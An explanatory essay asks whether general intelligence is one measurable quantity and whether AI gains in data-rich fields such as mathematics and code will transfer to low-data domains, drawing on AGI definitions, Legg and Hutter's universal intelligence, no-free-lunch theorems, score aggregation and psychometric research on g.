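# Is General Intelligence One Thing, and Does AI Progress Carry Over to Domains with Little Data?

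## What do people mean by general intelligence, fast takeoff and low-data domains?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of mental task. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century over whether people have a single ability of this sort. AI researchers later adopted the phrase in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which very roughly means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Some AI forecasters treat intelligence as a quantity that machines are steadily gaining, and they expect success in language, images and computer code to spread to everything else. Their critics answer that no such quantity exists, that AI has advanced one field at a time, and that much economically important work provides too little data for a machine to learn from.

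AI results in mathematics have prompted the latest round of this argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. A few weeks later, the company published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Frank (2026) notes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that some people now expect AI to "solve physics" and cure cancer soon.

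Someone who expects AI progress to spread would say that a model's excellence at proofs and programs predicts quite a lot about how well it would run a laboratory, a robot or a company. On this view, a proof, an experiment and a business plan share much of the same work, such as keeping a long chain of steps in order, noticing an error and trying another route, so a model that gets better at this work gets better at all three.

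The doubters focus on the data and feedback a model had to learn from. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all offer plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* summarises the physicist Matthew Schwartz's view that most of science is unlike mathematics, where one can state a problem in full and check the answer with certainty. Business decisions are probably even harder to check. A chief executive who closes a factory finds out over several years whether that was wise, and never sees what would have happened if it had stayed open.

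### Three senses of general intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. Forecasting requires distinguishing three senses of "general intelligence".

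In the **breadth sense**, general intelligence means being able to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition of AGI of this kind in 2025, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A thousand separate programs behind one menu, including one that translates, one that plays chess and one that fills in tax forms, would have breadth and nothing else. Improving the translator would not improve the chess program, and the bundle could not learn anything its makers left out. A large language model is a more familiar example of a broad system, but a slow learner, since it acquires its breadth from an enormous amount of text. Whether a common factor underlies its scores on different tasks is an empirical question.

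Limiting general intelligence to "cognitive" tasks is also a choice. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) observes that some definitions leave out physical tasks while others require them. A system that passes every written exam could still fail a physical test. The best known is the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

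In the **single-quantity sense**, general intelligence is one underlying magnitude that a system can have more or less of and that raises its performance on most tasks. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give the name "intelligence realism" to the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity measurable across all systems. "Intelligence pluralism" is their name for the view that there are many capacities, each tied to its own context, which no universal measure can capture. An artificial example of a single quantity without breadth or learning is a program that plays any board game from its written rules by searching ahead. The number of positions it examines per second is one magnitude, and raising that number improves its play in most games. The program still cannot write a letter, and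 it is no better at a game after a thousand matches than after one. (This stretches the definition a bit, because "most tasks" here means most board games.)

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes general intelligence as breadth from general intelligence as a single quantity. Let f(t) be a system's performance on task t. Its generality is the average of f(t) over all the tasks in some environment. Realists also hold that a hidden property I produces the performance on each task through some function g_t, so that f(t) = g_t(I). In the paper, I may be a list of several numbers. The single-quantity sense is the case where the list has only one.

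They illustrate the difference with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains for the best average over all three sports. Another tries to capture a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports place incompatible demands on the design. The incompatibility is an assumption of the story, so it is not evidence that real systems lack a common quantity. But the example does show that an engineer can aim for broad ability without believing that a single quantity underlies it.

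Psychology's general factor, or g (a different g from the function above), adds to the confusion. Scores on nearly all tests in a battery correlate positively with one another, so people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on number puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and g is a statistical summary of those correlations in a given population. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that one can treat g as shorthand for the correlations without taking it for their cause. So g could be real as a statistic even if no single quantity produced it. It also describes differences among the members of one population, not differences between people and chimpanzees or machines.

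In the **learning sense**, general intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills from limited experience. The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* says that "General intelligence means learning fast" and gives the example of AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar may be the stronger player at first, but human players can study how it plays, find its weaknesses and start to win, while AlphaStar doesn't adapt to them. A system can be intelligent in this sense but not in the other two. For example, a robot arm that mastered any new grip after two demonstrations would learn very efficiently, but it would learn only grips, and whatever made it quick might not help with anything else.

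Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities or on skill acquisition. He picked the definitions and did the scoring himself, so another judge might reach different results, but the answer can vary with the definition even if his particular scores are wrong.

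### How systems learn, and what they learn from

A **narrow system** is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is the standard example. A **general method** is a technique that works in many domains, even if each resulting system is narrow. Deep learning is a general method that trains a network of simple units by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called "weights", to reduce the network's errors. Engineers have used it for translation, image recognition and speech recognition, but a program for one of these may be useless for the others.

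There is no sharp line between narrow and general AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. But someone who sees these tasks as part of a single field would call AlphaFold 3 narrow.

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. They first **pretrain** it for weeks or months on a large general dataset of billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns patterns that many tasks share. They then **fine-tune** it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

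**In-context learning** happens later, when someone uses the model. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, such as sentences in an invented language with their translations, and the model learns the task from them. Its weights do not change, so the new skill lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** is training by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, sets out the procedure. The model receives a problem x and produces an answer y. A checking function v then compares the answer with the known solution and returns a fixed reward if it is correct (the *Tulu 3* team used 10) and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

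v(x, y) − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without this second term, training could increase the reward while damaging the model's other abilities. *Tulu 3* needed only about 30,000 problems with checkers, half of them mathematics and half instructions whose fulfilment a program can confirm. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that the usual check for code is to run the program against a set of tests and give a reward when it passes. This kind of training requires a checker, and nobody has one for a marketing strategy.

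**Transfer** occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. **Sample efficiency** is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one model learns to read X-rays from 500 labelled images and another needs 50,000 to do equally well, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient. This may be because of transfer from earlier training on ordinary photographs, or because the first model has a better learning algorithm, which would make it more efficient without any transfer.

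A **low-data domain** is a field in which relevant examples or feedback are few, slow, costly or unrecorded. A domain may have only one of these problems. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares teaching a robot to walk with teaching it to hammer a nail. A company can teach walking in a simulation, where years of practice take a few hours, because the floor stays still and is easy to simulate. Hammering is harder because the simulation has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right, and a small error can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer. So whether someone can produce reliable practice without much time or money matters more than how many recordings of a task exist.

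### Fast takeoff and transformative AI

A **fast takeoff** is a transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI too quick for institutions to respond. Authors differ on the speed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) repeats a common contrast between a slow takeoff, which lasts years, and a fast one, which lasts months or even minutes. A legislature would probably be too late even if the takeoff lasted months, but a company's own engineers could act in a few months, though not in a few minutes.

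The term "roughly human-level" is also vague. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below human level in others. Such a system may never go through a stage where it is about as capable as a person.

**Transformative AI** is AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition sets no time limit, so AI that transformed an economy over forty years without a fast takeoff would still count.

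### Three claims to test

Critics of the rapid forecasts make three claims, and they often make them in one breath.

1. The single-quantity claim: fast takeoff presupposes that intelligence is a single quantity.
2. The narrow-history claim: the history of AI is mostly one of narrow progress.
3. The data claim: progress in data-rich domains will not carry over to data-poor ones.

The single-quantity claim is that a fast takeoff requires intelligence to be one quantity. It is based on the picture of a machine that repeatedly uses its intelligence to increase its intelligence, which seems to need one thing that keeps growing. Kevin Kelly argues on his site The Technium that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed a one-dimensional view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence*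 (2014) did much to spread the idea of a fast takeoff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. The single-quantity claim counts against a fast takeoff only when combined with a second claim, that no such quantity exists.

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* says that AI progress has consisted of solving narrow tasks, such as playing chess or identifying objects in images, with systems that are typically useless for anything else. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes people who argue that because progress has been narrow and gradual, there is no path to sudden human-level AI, and therefore catastrophe is not imminent. This argument assumes that the future will resemble the past.

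Even if the data claim is true, it hardly matters for transformative AI unless some of the industries that could transform an economy have little data.

None of the three claims follows from the others. If general methods produced nearly all of AI's progress, the narrow-history claim would be false, but the data claim could still be true, because a method that works everywhere may need many new examples for each task. The data claim could also be false even if AI's history is one narrow system after another. Transfer only requires that two tasks overlap, so training on simulated molecules might help a great deal with real ones and with nothing else.

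The single-quantity claim can also be false while the other two are true. A contributor to the online discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* suggests that a takeoff might not involve general intelligence, only an ability to optimise very well in one critical area. If that area were AI research, the takeoff could begin with a narrow system that was hopeless at chemistry, and both of the other claims would still hold. Conversely, if a takeoff does require a single quantity, it would still require one even if skill in mathematics had turned out to bring laboratory skill with it.

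Even though these claims are logically independent, one piece of evidence can bear on several of them. For example, a finding that abilities tend to improve together would make transfer to new fields somewhat more likely. People also interpret evidence according to their own view of intelligence. Larger models do better across many tests, and Oldenburg and colleagues describe how realists take this as a sign that models are converging on one universal capacity, while pluralists see a collection of separate, task-specific improvements.

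## Can general intelligence be defined without arbitrary choices?

Anyone who scores a system by its average performance over many tasks must decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. If those choices are arbitrary, a ranking of systems by general intelligence partly reflects the preferences of whoever made it. The most ambitious attempt to avoid this includes every task that a computer could generate.

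### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses dozens of definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then turns that sentence into a formula, in which an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

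The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. (Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1.)
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
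- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to do well on average if they favor simple explanations.

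The formula ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue very low, because Deep Blue can act in only one environment, chess, which is not a very simple one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations ranks higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or work out an agent's exact score, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

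Two papers object to how the measure weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments are complicated.

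A bigger problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. If the machine had a built-in command for chess, chess would become a very simple environment and Deep Blue would move up the ranking. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That is harmless for many purposes in computer science, but an environment's weight here is 2 to the power of −K, so a ten-bit change in K changes the weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

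In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. They describe an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, which is allowed as long as every other environment keeps some weight. An agent that starts with the heavenly action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the hellish action scores below 0.001, however well either does elsewhere. Swapping heaven and hell reverses their ranking. They can use this method to push AIXI's score as close to zero as they like. With a related construction, they can bring any computable agent's score as close as they like to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing.

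These machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. They report that one serious attempt to find the natural machines failed. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to choose the standard. So the formula still depends on an arbitrary choice. All the machines a sensible person would pick may still give similar rankings, as Legg and Hutter expected, but this is hard to check because nobody can calculate the scores.

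### What if every problem counts the same?

If all problems in a finite collection are given equal weight, which might seem fairer, every method gets the same score. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for search algorithms, which look for the best option among many. Equal weighting is impossible for infinitely many environments.

Let X be a finite set of options and Y a finite set of possible costs. A problem f assigns a cost to every option, and the collection contains every possible assignment. An algorithm a examines options one at a time. It may use the costs it has already seen, and it never examines the same option twice. After m steps it has an ordered list d of m costs. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

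Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability of getting the list d and each sum runs over all problems f, counting each one once. In other words, if every problem is equally likely, every list of results is as likely with one algorithm as with the other. Any score based on those lists must therefore have the same average for both.

Three closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, illustrate why. There are eight ways to fill them. The second box someone opens contains a 1 in exactly four of the eight cases, however they use what they saw in the first box to choose it. The first box carries no information about the others, so no strategy is better than another on average. For the same reason, an algorithm that always climbs uphill is no better at finding a summit, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that always goes downhill.

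But in real landscapes, places near a summit tend to be high too. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all algorithms tie over a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would produce a jumble of cliffs, and the theorem applies only if that jumble is as likely as the Alps. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

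*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar reply for machine learning. The theorem there is that every learner classifies 50% of unseen examples correctly, on average over all possible ways of sorting examples into two classes. Almost all of those ways are random noise, which no short program can describe. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most sets of labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, then trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned patterns that held for new examples, although the "images" had no spatial structure.

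This is good evidence that one general method can work in very different fields. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the vision networks were trained on the airline data before they predicted delays.

The theorem rules out a system that beats all others on average over every logically possible problem, but it allows one that beats people at every task they care about, because those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of the collection. It also doesn't imply that every field needs its own specialised method. People, too, do no better than random guessers when averaged over all possible problems, so if the theorem showed that broad competence was impossible, it would show the same about people. We can call a person more capable than a random guesser only if we give some problems more weight than others.

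### Measuring how fast a system learns

A different approach is to measure learning instead of performance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. The definition controls for priors and experience because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

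This is the learning sense of general intelligence, and it rightly excludes Deep Blue, whose strength at chess came from its engineers. But it doesn't specify which tasks are in scope. Suppose one learner needs 10 hours to pick up a new language and 100 hours to pick up a new board game, and another needs 100 hours for the language and 10 for the game. Which learner is more efficient depends on how many languages and games the scope includes. Chollet accepts this, writing that intelligence is "inherently tied to a scope of application", and he recommends testing general AI against human intelligence, starting from knowledge similar to what humans have. That is a sensible choice for someone who wants a humanlike machine, but the definition doesn't require it.

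The choice of test length can also change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads 936 to 900.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. A mathematician who learned slowly for forty years and now proves deep theorems seems intelligent, but would probably rate low on Chollet's definition.

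### Turning many abilities into one number

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that these choices are unavoidable. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get a single scale, someone has to sort the tasks into types, weight each type, measure performance on each, and combine the results. If a Model X assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

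How abilities are grouped into subjects matters as much as how the subjects are weighted. A test with equal marks for reading, writing and arithmetic gives language two thirds of the total, but merging reading and writing into one subject with the same marks as arithmetic reduces that share to half.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and every human could fail a test based on dolphins' abilities. This objection is probably less serious for forecasting, because someone who wants to know whether machines will replace human workers has a good reason to care about the tasks those workers do.

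Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is also weaker where abilities are correlated. If three systems score 30, 60 and 90 respectively on each of two skills, every weighting of the skills puts them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this, writing that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They think the correlations are weak between species and to some extent within them. Researchers can measure how strong the correlations are among AI systems.

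Where abilities don't go together, a small example shows how much depends on the method. System A scores 90 on one skill and 30 on another. System B scores 60 on both. Let w be the weight of the skill on which A scores 90, so that the other skill has weight 1 − w. The weighted averages are

A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B: 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60

A wins only if w, the weight on its better skill, is greater than one half. At exactly one half, A and B tie. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, puts B ahead because a low score reduces it more than it reduces the average. A gets the square root of 2,700, or about 52, and B gets 60. Someone who prefers the geometric mean could still put A ahead by giving its better skill a weight above about 0.63.

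The same disagreement has come up over how to score AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, as described in Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), divide human cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, visual processing and speed, and take the ordinary average of the scores. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets a very high score in one area make up for total failure in another. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing new long-term memories, and he thinks such a gap holds back everything else.

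He therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

score = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in area i. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. The formula becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

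GPT-5's score of 16% depends on an arbitrary constant. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With ten areas, a constant a thousand times larger would have doubled GPT-5's score to about 32%, and one a thousand times smaller would have halved it to about 8%. The ordinary average also depends on an arbitrary choice, because it changes with how the areas are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate areas, in which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40. If they had counted long-term memory as one area with a score of 20, GPT-5's total would have been about 62% instead of 58%.

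Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard abstract puzzles. This is weak support for the stricter average, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human cognitive ability are not in the same units. His objection that an ordinary average lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones is more convincing. The stricter average is probably the better guide for a job that needs every ability at once, but the ordinary average may be more accurate for a company that can use a database for memory.

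Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring only generality. They look at both average performance and how success falls as tasks get harder, since two systems with the same average may differ in whether they fail at hard tasks or trivial ones. This adds useful detail, but it requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how difficult each one is.

### Does "no unique scale" mean "incoherent"?

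Some critics, including Bruiger (2021), go further and conclude that the concept itself lacks coherence. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger argues that intelligence is always measured by someone, with a particular yardstick and for particular purposes.

Many concepts that people use without trouble also lack a unique scale. There is no single correct way to weigh a bad back against poor eyesight, but doctors can still tell that some patients are healthier than others. A weightlifter and a rock climber are strong in different ways. Economists use prices to add up a country's output, so whether an economy that makes more cars and less wheat than last year has grown or shrunk can depend on which year's prices they use. If lacking a unique scale made a concept incoherent, all of these concepts would be incoherent too.

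These concepts still allow comparisons when the weights don't matter. An economy that makes more of everything has grown, whatever prices are used to measure it. Likewise, a system C that scores 95 and 65 on the two skills above beats both A and B, whatever the weights and whichever average one uses. Other comparisons need only rough agreement on the weights. A system that scores 90 and 50 beats B on the weighted average whenever the first skill's weight is more than a quarter, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the winner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of comparison when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". In Fourati's results, every average that gives GPT-5 and GPT-4 different scores puts GPT-5 ahead, though its score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average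 and more than three times as high on his own measure.

Even "better at everything" needs a limit on what counts as everything. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. Given any two agents, they can build an environment that, once the agents act differently, rewards only the one that would otherwise have lost. The full collection includes environments that reward only a particular foolish move. People wouldn't put such environments on a list of jobs they want done, and one system could well beat another at every job on that list.

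When the list of tasks is long, though, one side rarely does better on all of them. A machine might beat people at 999 tasks out of 1,000 but not at the last one, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep gaps of this kind. Whether the gap matters depends on the task, since few people would care if the machine couldn't whistle but many would care if it couldn't notice its own mistakes.

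If C beats B on every skill, we can rank C higher, but we don't know whether it is twice as intelligent or 10% more intelligent. A graph of intelligence over time has to show that difference. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that claims of general intelligence with no stated distribution of tasks are "not false but undefined", and that a small change in the distribution can overturn a claim that held before. Once someone names the tasks and weights, other people can check a claim such as "this system's score has doubled" and test whether it still holds under different weights.

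## Is human intelligence general?

Many definitions of AGI take people as the standard, because people seem to be the one clear example of general intelligence. Test scores support this, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. So does technology, since no other animal does anything similar to flying aircraft or exploring the seabed. But the first is evidence about differences among people and the second is about differences between people and other species, so an explanation of one might not explain the other.

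### What Spearman found

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in several school subjects and in telling musical pitches apart. A correlation of 1 between two subjects would mean the results matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | | |
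| English | .78 | .67 | | | | |
| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | |
| Loading on g | .958 | .882 | .803 | .750 | .673 | .646 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The bottom row gives each subject's "loading", which is its correlation with the general factor. If the general factor were the only thing two subjects had in common, multiplying their loadings would give their correlation. For English and pitch, .803 × .673 is .54, which matches the table. For maths and music, the product is .48 and the actual correlation is .51. The six loadings therefore reproduce the fifteen correlations fairly well.

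Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between children that the factor accounts for. The share is 92% in classics, 42% in music and 63% on average. Spearman's figures are unusually high. The same calculation gives 48% for a Scottish sample that took a modern battery of eleven tests, and 40 to 50% is typical. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%.

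That leaves about half of the differences unexplained. Scott Alexander mentions in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test. That score is in the top 1%, which is impressive for someone selected only for chess, but some professors at the local university probably score higher.

A single factor also doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests. In the Scottish sample, scores on copying patterns with blocks and assembling puzzle pieces correlate at .58, but the two tests' loadings on that factor predict a correlation of only .39. Both tests involve shapes, and psychologists usually account for such cases by adding "group factors" for spatial, verbal and other families of tests.

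Finding a general factor doesn't show what causes it, because one appears whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, whatever the reason. Statisticians can also describe the same table equally well with several factors and no general one.

### Why do people's abilities go together?

Spearman suggested a common cause, which he called "mental energy", although he didn't know what it was physically. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later proposed that the cause was the speed or efficiency of neural processes. If every task depends on such a property, people who have more of it will tend to do better at everything. This is the single-quantity sense of general intelligence applied to people. The main objection in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the property is, how it works in the brain or how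 it develops.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. In his theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called "bonds", and each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, whose quality varies from person to person, and each test adds up the quality of 50 bonds chosen at random. Two tests will share 25 bonds on average. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the number in each test, so it will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Every pair of tests will probably correlate positively, even though no single bond affects every test.

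Thomson's theory also explains why complicated tests tend to have higher loadings. A test that used 80 of the bonds would share about 40 with a 50-bond test, and their correlation would be about 0.63 (40 divided by the square root of 80 × 50). A test that used only 20 bonds would share about 10 with the 50-bond test, and their correlation would be about 0.32.

But some similar tests correlate less than the theory would suggest, and some dissimilar ones correlate more. Repeating a list of digits forwards must use many of the same bonds as repeating it backwards, yet the scores are only modestly correlated. Scores on vocabulary tests and abstract visual puzzles have a consistently high correlation, even though the tests look completely different. Defenders of the theory can answer that nobody knows which bonds a test uses, so tests that look different may still share many. This is a fair answer,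 but it makes the theory hard to refute.

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan et al., 2006) showed that such interactions can produce the positive manifold without any common cause. Its equations are of a kind ecologists use for species that benefit one another.

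A simplified version with two abilities shows how it works. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that vocabulary and reasoning would reach on their own, and let each ability gain a fifth of the other's final level:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2 × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + 0.2 × x₁

Suppose Ben has a K of 50 for both reasoning and vocabulary. He ends up at 62.5 in both. Anna has the same K for reasoning but a K of 100 for vocabulary. She ends up at about 73 in reasoning and 115 in vocabulary, so she reasons better than Ben only because her K for vocabulary is higher. If K₁ and K₂ were unrelated across a population and varied equally, the final abilities would still correlate at about 0.38.

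*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* compared mutualism with two other explanations, using data on 785 people aged 14 to 25. The researchers tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. People who started with better vocabularies had improved more at abstract visual puzzles, and people who started out better at the puzzles had gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes best. This supports mutualism, but the study covers only two abilities, at an age when the positive manifold already exists, since Spearman found it in schoolchildren. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* allows that all three explanations could be partly true.

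The explanations differ on whether training one skill should improve others. If mutualism is right, teaching someone vocabulary should eventually improve their reasoning. If Thomson is right, vocabulary lessons should help only with tasks that share the elements they trained. And if a fixed property of the brain causes the correlations, the lessons needn't improve reasoning at all. So a population could show a strong general factor even if practising one skill barely improved its members' other skills.

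### The comparison with strength

"Strength" is a useful word even though a weightlifter and a rock climber are strong in different ways. Alexander thinks this is because different kinds of strength go together often enough, and that "intelligence" is useful for the same reason. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, the word "strength" would be useless.

He compares two correlations. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, is 0.72, and the correlation between grip strength in the dominant hand and the other hand is 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that about three quarters of the students who are above average in mathematics are also above average in the verbal part.

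This comparison is imperfect. Squeezing with the left hand is almost the same task as squeezing with the right, while algebra and reading comprehension are different subjects, so 0.72 is surprisingly high. But both SAT scores come from the same sort of exam, and some students are better at exams. Arm strength and leg strength would make a better comparison.

The more useful part of the analogy is that strength has several known causes. Age weakens all the muscles, testosterone enlarges them all, and athletes train most of them. Alexander lists similar causes for mental abilities, including schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and differences in the brain. These causes could make mental abilities correlate even if none of them is a single thing called intelligence.

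Strength also shows that when two abilities are correlated across people, training one won't necessarily improve the other. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but someone who spends a year doing only biceps curls will not get much better at squats.

### People and chimpanzees

A factor analysis of human test scores can detect only what varies among the people who took the tests. Nearly every adult can speak, so the ability to speak contributes almost nothing to differences between adults' scores, even though it is one of the largest differences between people and chimpanzees. Schooling explains some of the differences among people, but giving a chimpanzee the same schooling wouldn't close the gap between the species.

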